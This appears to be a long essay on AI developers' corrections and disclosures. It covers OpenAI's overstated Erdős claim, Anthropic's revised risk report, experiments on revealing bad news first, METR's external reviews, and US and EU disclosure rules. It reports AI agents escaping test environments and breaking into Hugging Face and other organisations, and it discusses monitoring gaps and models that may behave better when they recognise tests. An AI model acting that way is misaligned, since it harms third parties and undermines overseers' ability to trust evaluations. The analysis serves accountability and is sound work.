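People who learn that a speaker has misled others may start to doubt things they had already accepted. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* describes experiments in which participants learned that the source of some false claims had a conflict of interest or a record of misleading people. They found the source less credible and relied less on what it had told them, whether it was an individual speaker or a news outlet. An AI developer already has a conflict of interest, and a public error starts to give it a record of misleading people too.

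A developer's misstatements can also damage trust in its competitors. *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, a study of news reporting, found that people who saw an example of misreporting lost trust in the outlet responsible and also grew more sceptical of other outlets, even those on the opposing side. The study measured only immediate reactions, and the researchers doubt that a single story has a lasting effect on people's loyalties.

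Outside checks can make up for much of the trust a developer loses after a public mistake. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader would normally give a developer's mathematical claim a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% after a public mistake, and that outside mathematicians endorse 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If they endorse the developer's next proof, the reader should be about 97% confident in it, compared with 99% if the mistake had never happened.

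### OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult mathematical problems, many of which were still unsolved decades after his death. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists which of them are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had made progress on some of the open ones.

The early posts about GPT-5's work on Erdős problems were fairly modest, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

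Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing" and that OpenAI staff apologised. Weil's post and most of the others have since been deleted.

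The claim became stronger as people inside the company repeated it, much as messages did in the retelling experiments. "Listed as open" became "previously unsolved", and "found solutions" could mean either locating existing answers or working out new ones. The Decoder criticised another OpenAI researcher for using that ambiguous phrase while knowing what the model had done.

After the withdrawal, some people underestimated the model instead. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Bloom said GPT-5 had found references, and it was Weil who presented the results as new. Finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is a useful skill, and Bloom called it "impressive enough" without exaggeration. Deleting the post mainly protected people who hadn't seen it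 yet. If OpenAI had left it up with a prominent correction, more readers might have learned what GPT-5 could do.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. It disproved the 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Readers who remembered October had good reason to doubt OpenAI's word, but they could now rely on the outside verification instead.

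That sort of checking takes time, and a company that waits for it may see a competitor publish first. But one message to Bloom before posting would probably have been enough to check the October claim.

### Anthropic's correction to a risk document

Outsiders can check a risk rating less easily than a proof, so they depend more on the developer to find its own errors. On 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, on the risk that the model would cause harm by acting on its own. The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so".

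Three days later, Anthropic replaced the document and put a dated changelog at the front. The corrected *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) claims a path only for the kinds of misalignment Anthropic had identified in Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the passage doesn't cover all future alignment risks.

Anthropic also weakened the promise by lowering its goal. It first claimed to have a path to keeping risks low, but in the revised version it claimed only a path to "significant improvement", which might not be enough to keep them low. The changelog entry mentions the narrower range of risks but not the lower goal.

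Another changelog entry matters more for judging the safeguards. In it, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed (deliberately tried to defeat) one key component of its system for monitoring the model's training, not the full system. Anthropic left the overall rating unchanged, which may be right, but it didn't explain in the changelog how much the rating had depended on the test.

These criticisms concern a correction that many companies would have made silently. Anthropic told readers which sections to reread, though few would have noticed a changed sentence in a long technical document.

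### Experiments on revealing bad news first

The calculation about publishing bad news assumed that people judge a company more harshly when someone else reveals the news. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on "stealing thunder", in which a person or organisation reveals its own bad news before others do. In some early mock-trial studies, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if the defence brought up the damaging evidence before the prosecution did.

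Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, tested how people respond when a company discloses bad news about itself. In their first experiment, 65 Dutch students read that an invented drug company's cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. Half read that the company had announced this itself, and the others read that an outside agency had. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those told that the company had made the announcement, 59% ordered one, compared with 13% of the others.

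In the second experiment, students read about a chemical company that had spilled waste into the Rhine. Those who had read that the company was already in trouble rated its trustworthiness 2.83 out of 5 if it reported the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group did. When the company had a good record, the ratings were 2.77 and 2.78. In a third experiment, about an insurer that wrongly rejected claims, disclosing the failure also helped only when the company had a poor reputation. People may not have expected honesty from such a company, and so gave it more credit.

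Those experiments were small, and larger samples suggest a smaller benefit. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) pooled six of their experiments, some unpublished, covering 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. They trusted him more if he confessed than if someone else exposed him. The effect size was r = 0.13, a correlation that would be 0 if it made no difference who broke the news. Researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

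Adding an explanation to the confession also increased trust. In the main experiment, the politician scored 3.76 out of 9 for trustworthiness when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. He scored 5.63 if he also explained why he was confessing and 5.73 if he explained how he had found the problem. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one. For the pooled data, the paper reports the same effect size for adding an explanation as for confessing, but its test statistics imply that the explanation added only about half as much.

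A developer that discovers a failure before it understands the cause can benefit from describing straight away how it found the problem. The public has less reason to be reassured, because an organisation can improve its reputation this way without revealing anything more about what it did.

*Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found no benefit from confessing first when participants were aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. People attached to the brand judged the confession more favourably than others did. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that confessing first worked better than waiting when a product had caused harm. Findings on which kinds of crisis it suits are mixed.

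Many people distrust AI companies, so these companies might gain more than most from admitting their failures. But readers could take an announcement that a model has broken into another company as a boast about the model's skill, and those who suspect a sales pitch may give the developer no credit for honesty.

The experiments also don't test keeping a secret that nobody discovers, the option that tempts companies most. They compare confessing with being exposed by someone else, so they can't show whether a company does better by confessing than by never being found out.

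### AI agents that hacked other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the OpenAI incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its infrastructure. The company didn't know whose system it was and had told the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was therefore the first to disclose its models' role, but not the break-in itself.

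OpenAI then released details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions at a briefing on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune also noted that when Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI eventually published a full technical report, which sets out changes to its security, monitoring and incident handling.

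The delay is partly understandable. A company that publishes a detailed account in the first week may have to correct it in the third, and readers will trust the second account less. OpenAI could still have listed what it knew, what it didn't know yet and when it expected to report again. It promised a report in its July statement but gave no date.

Anthropic's disclosure was closer to the confessions in the experiments. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the incidents, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the public might never have found out about them.

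Anthropic explained how it had found the incidents, and the same kind of explanation helped the politician in the experiment. But Anthropic also revealed that it had overlooked the earliest incident for about three months and had started looking only after a competitor's failure. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues warn that such details help only when they reflect well on whoever is confessing.

### Whether penalties teach companies to stay silent

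By October, the European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

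A company watching this could conclude that Anthropic would have been better off saying nothing. Call the expected penalty for a failure that a company reports itself F_own, the penalty if someone else exposes it F_found, and the chance of exposure p. If the company considers only penalties, reporting is the cheaper choice when

F_own < p × F_found.

If reported and hidden failures carry the same penalty, reporting never saves a company money, even when exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is 10%, reporting saves money only when the penalty for a reported failure is less than a tenth of the penalty for a hidden one. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Even if every exposed failure that a company had hidden drew the maximum fine, a company with a 10% chance of exposure would save money by reporting only if it expected a fine below 0.3% of its yearly sales.

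Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for failures, since a company that never searches has none to disclose. Anthropic had to search 141,000 runs to find its three incidents.

Fully protecting developers that disclose their failures would be a mistake. The organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and a developer that could escape all consequences by publishing a post would have less reason to secure its test environments. The Commission also seems to have objected to how little the companies disclosed, which could encourage others to disclose more. That effect will depend on whether the Commission treats a company that came forward more leniently than one that hid a failure. As of 6 December it had not opened an investigation, so there is no evidence yet of how developers will react.

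American aviation regulators encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for those who report their own violations. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it to NASA, which removes the pilot's name and shares the safety lesson. If the pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still record a violation but generally waives the penalty. Crimes and accidents aren't covered. The FAA also usually doesn't fine an airline that reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix.

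In American medicine, the law protects reports of errors more than the people involved. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't use those analyses in court. Patients' medical records can still be used as evidence.

AI regulators could adopt the airline rule more easily than the anonymous one, because there are so few frontier developers that removing a developer's name from a report would do little to hide its identity. They could give the most protection to reports of near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment but didn't reach anyone else's systems. A scheme like this probably wouldn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, just as aviation's doesn't cover accidents. Staff who report a problem inside their company would need separate protection, because leniency towards the company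 doesn't stop it from firing them.

### How to write a correction

A correction should tell readers five things. The table compares them with Anthropic's changelog entry about its path to keeping risks low.

| What to include | Why readers need it | Anthropic's entry of 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer said before | People who saw the claim can recognise it. | It names the sections but doesn't quote the old wording. |
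| What the developer now knows | They can replace the old belief with a better one. | It explains that the passage covers only failures like those in Mythos Preview. |
| Why the statement changed | They can tell a mistake from new evidence or outside pressure. | It gives only a wish to clarify. |
| What else depended on it | They can reconsider other conclusions. | It doesn't cover this. |
| Where to find the old text | They can judge for themselves how much changed. | It gives no link. |

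Developers are most likely to neglect the fourth item, because it can turn a small correction into a large one. Here is a correction that includes all five (the details are invented):

> On 3 March we wrote that our monitoring system had caught 96 of 100 simulated attacks. We had tested only the part that flags suspicious activity, not the part that alerts our staff. An engineer noticed the mistake on 9 March while planning the next test. We had relied on this result when we rated the risk of sabotage "low", so we have withdrawn that rating until we test the whole system in April. The original text is at the end of this page.

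The correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim. If a vice president made the claim on social media, a note on page 40 of a system card is not enough. *Crisis leadership*, a review of more than 30 crises, recommends that the chief executive speak when an organisation must revise earlier statements. That would be excessive for a wrong page number but sensible for a withdrawn safety rating.

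If customers have been relying on a safeguard that doesn't work as described, the developer should contact them before publishing the correction. A hospital that learns about the fault from a news story will have lost hours when it could have switched the model off.

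## Having the claims checked, and what the rules require

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth break-in by the company's models in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization. The incident dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's July search of some 141,000 test runs had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, more than twice as long as the oldest case in the July disclosure.

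METR didn't find that incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either if it hadn't had to hand over the files.

### What an outside evaluator can check

Suppose a developer writes that its monitoring caught 96 of 100 simulated attacks, and that the risk of sabotage is therefore low. An evaluator with full access could read the 100 transcripts to check the count, and ask who designed the attacks and whether the people who built the monitor had seen them beforehand. It could question whether success against simulated attacks justifies calling the risk low. It could also read what the developer cut from the public version, such as a description of the four attacks that got through, which may all have used the same trick.

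METR has done much of this checking for Anthropic. In March 2026 it read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR then published an updated review, anticipating that Anthropic would change the public report.

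An evaluator can do only what its agreement with the developer allows. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days of access to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. If some of the 212 scores had been wrong, METR could easily have missed the errors.

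METR saw far more evidence for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that there were redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning for themselves and have to take the conclusions largely on trust. That is still better than taking Anthropic's word, since METR doesn't sell models.

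On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

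Gyges (2026) rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the arrangement began. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority. The social ties are a conflict of interest too, but they didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic sharply that autumn.

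Full access and complete independence wouldn't be enough for evaluators to check companies' claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught a model to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that can be confirmed or refuted. AI evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as evidence, without the kind of established definitions that accountants have for revenue.

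### What METR added to Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August 2026, shows how much a review can change what readers learn. Anthropic based its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models probably couldn't do much in secret, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the company was wrong. It also listed weaknesses in the argument. For example, models might recognise tests, and behave better in them, more often than Anthropic believed.

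The report's new "low" rating for misalignment is separate from Anthropic's loss of confidence about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

The unreleased Model 2 is relevant both to checking developers' claims and to what the rules require. Anthropic told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains without intending to release. But staff were using it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they wrote software and generated training data with it. Anthropic considered it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

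METR gave its verdict on the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

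How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because training gave it good aims, a more capable model trained in the same way may be safe too. If it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the rating becomes less reliable with each increase in capability. A hospital planning to use Anthropic's models for five years would want to know which reason applied.

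People who read only the public report would have known the rating and many of Anthropic's doubts, but not that a reviewer found the case for alignment so weak. They would also have overestimated the company's monitoring, because examples that Anthropic had withheld led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also notes that some of the monitoring's weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version.

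Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold those examples, since a list of gaps in the monitoring could help someone exploit them. But it could have told readers whether the missing examples made the monitoring look stronger or weaker. A sentence such as "We have left out examples that make our monitoring look weaker" would have given an attacker very little useful information.

The public report does disclose embarrassing episodes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

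METR's agreement with the rating is also weaker support than it sounds. Jurkovic's team described their review as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't have caught an error in the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In November, METR examined the other question with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic believed the models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR found it plausible that they had. Someone could accurately report either that METR had endorsed Anthropic's risk rating or that it doubted the company's claim about the threshold.

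### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

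The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak thought the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

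OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't specify what the three had done.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information was shared. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away the design of an unreleased model, even to a well-meaning recipient, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of people who embarrass it.

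The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues who don't know where the three went wrong can't tell what is safe to say. Suppose ten employees know about a faulty safeguard, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's falls to 40%. (These figures are invented.)

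OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting METR confirm that it can still do its work under that rule.

### What the rules cover

METR can criticise a misleading claim, but it can't fine anyone for it. Governments can issue fines under several sets of rules, but most of these cover only statements to a particular audience or about a particular kind of harm.

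| Rules | Overstatement | Understatement | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only about catastrophic risk | Only about catastrophic risk | Partly. Developers must publish some facts and report others privately to the state. |
| EU AI Act | In answers to the European Commission | In answers to the European Commission | Yes, if the Commission has asked |
| White House accord | No specific penalty | No specific penalty | Auditors may notice it, but the public may not hear. |
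| US securities law | If it matters to investors | If it matters to investors | If a filing requires the fact, or leaving it out makes a statement misleading |
| US consumer law | If it matters to customers | If it matters to customers | If leaving the fact out misleads customers |

### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest of these to a rule about AI announcements. It bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

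A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The ban therefore covers a false claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon, but not a false claim that it never makes mistakes in spreadsheets. Its wording also covers exaggeration, so a developer that invented a biological danger to impress investors could break the law.

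The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's February rating for biological and chemical weapons was too low because part of its protection was off. Anthropic apparently believed the protection was working, so it probably made the statement in good faith. It is harder to argue that a company could reasonably miss such a gap for almost a year. A court would also have to decide whether the error was material, given that a later review found no misuse.

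The ban would not cover some misleading statements about safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Even if the letter was misleading, a court might decide that it concerned a few small incidents and not a catastrophic risk.

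SB 53 also limits what developers can withhold. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, and a large developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments there and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which would include a model like Model 2. But California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, so officials may learn about an internal model long before the public does.

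Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a complaint from anyone else has no legal effect unless the attorney general takes it up. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or about 18 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its April 2026 rate. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't meant for that model.

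The dispute also shows that a developer can reduce its risk of breaking commitments by making fewer of them, whatever its motive. Mowshowitz records a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility.

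The law gives limited protection to staff in the position of OpenAI's three researchers. It protects safety employees who take certain serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator.

### European powers and American promises

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

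The word "incomplete" makes this the strongest of the rules against withholding information, and the Commission may soon use its powers against Anthropic and OpenAI. But the rule protects the Commission more than the public. A developer could answer every official question fully and still publish a slanted launch post, because the Act has no general ban on misleading the public about such a model. It is also less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company never puts on the market.

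In the United States, the White House has relied on companies' promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The dates implement a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against, which is close to Cotra's worry. An auditor's report would also be of little use to a hospital or a customer unless somebody published it.

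The White House obtained an earlier set of eight commitments from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They searched for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero. Two of those, Meta and Nvidia, are also in the 2026 accord.

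A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it, because Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies had published themselves. A company may have sound security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. OpenAI's high score may likewise partly reflect how much it publishes. But these were public promises, and a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them. Wang's team blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance. They recommend that companies report what they did about each promise, for example within six months.

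### Claims to investors and customers

US securities law bans false statements of fact that would matter to investors. It also bans half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can't sue over silence alone. But a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic is, can be liable for leaving out a fact that its filing had to include.

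Regulators have punished exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled people about their use of AI. Securities law can also apply to understatement. In 2021, an appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had said that security problems might happen, and the investors alleged that it already knew of one. An AI company that warns investors that its models "could" break into other systems should therefore check whether any already have.

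Consumer law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. Independent tests found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, and the FTC alleged that the company had trained it mainly on academic writing. The invented developer with the practice network misled its customers in a similar way.

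Both kinds of law are much weaker against vague boasts. Courts often treat a claim to have the world's best product as sales talk that no sensible person relies on, and they would probably treat "Welcome to the AGI era" the same way. A developer takes a greater legal risk by publishing a benchmark score, which someone can check, than by calling its model revolutionary.

### Whether compulsory disclosure informs anyone

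A common objection to making developers disclose more is that lawyers will write the disclosures. The safest text for a company is long, lists every conceivable danger and commits it to nothing. The risk section of Anthropic's share filing shows how long such a text can get. If every developer has to warn about rogue agents, even if it has never had one, the warning can't help a customer choose between developers.

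This is a good argument against asking developers to describe their risks in general terms. It is a much weaker one against asking them specific questions. Compare two disclosures from an invented company:

> Our models may behave in unexpected ways, including by accessing systems without authorisation, which could harm our reputation and results.

> In the past year, our models entered other organisations' systems without permission four times. We learned of one case only after seven months. We have searched 90% of our test records and will finish in March.

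A lawyer would prefer the first because nobody could prove it wrong. A regulator could get the second by asking how many times this had happened, how long each case went unnoticed and how much the company had searched. Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic a similar question about its internal models. For tests of dangerous abilities, regulators could borrow questions from the STREAM checklist.

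Specific questions also have drawbacks. A developer may look only for the problems listed on the form, and it may stop keeping records that could later contradict its answers. Regulators could let evaluators add questions each year, check a sample of the answers against the raw data and penalise missing records more heavily than honest mistakes. Some answers, such as how a developer guards its weights, should go only to the regulator and the evaluator.

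If the White House had required each company that made the 2023 promises to state whether it limited access to its model weights, most would probably have replied with a single cautious sentence. Wang and colleagues could still have learned more from those replies than from the 11 companies that said nothing.
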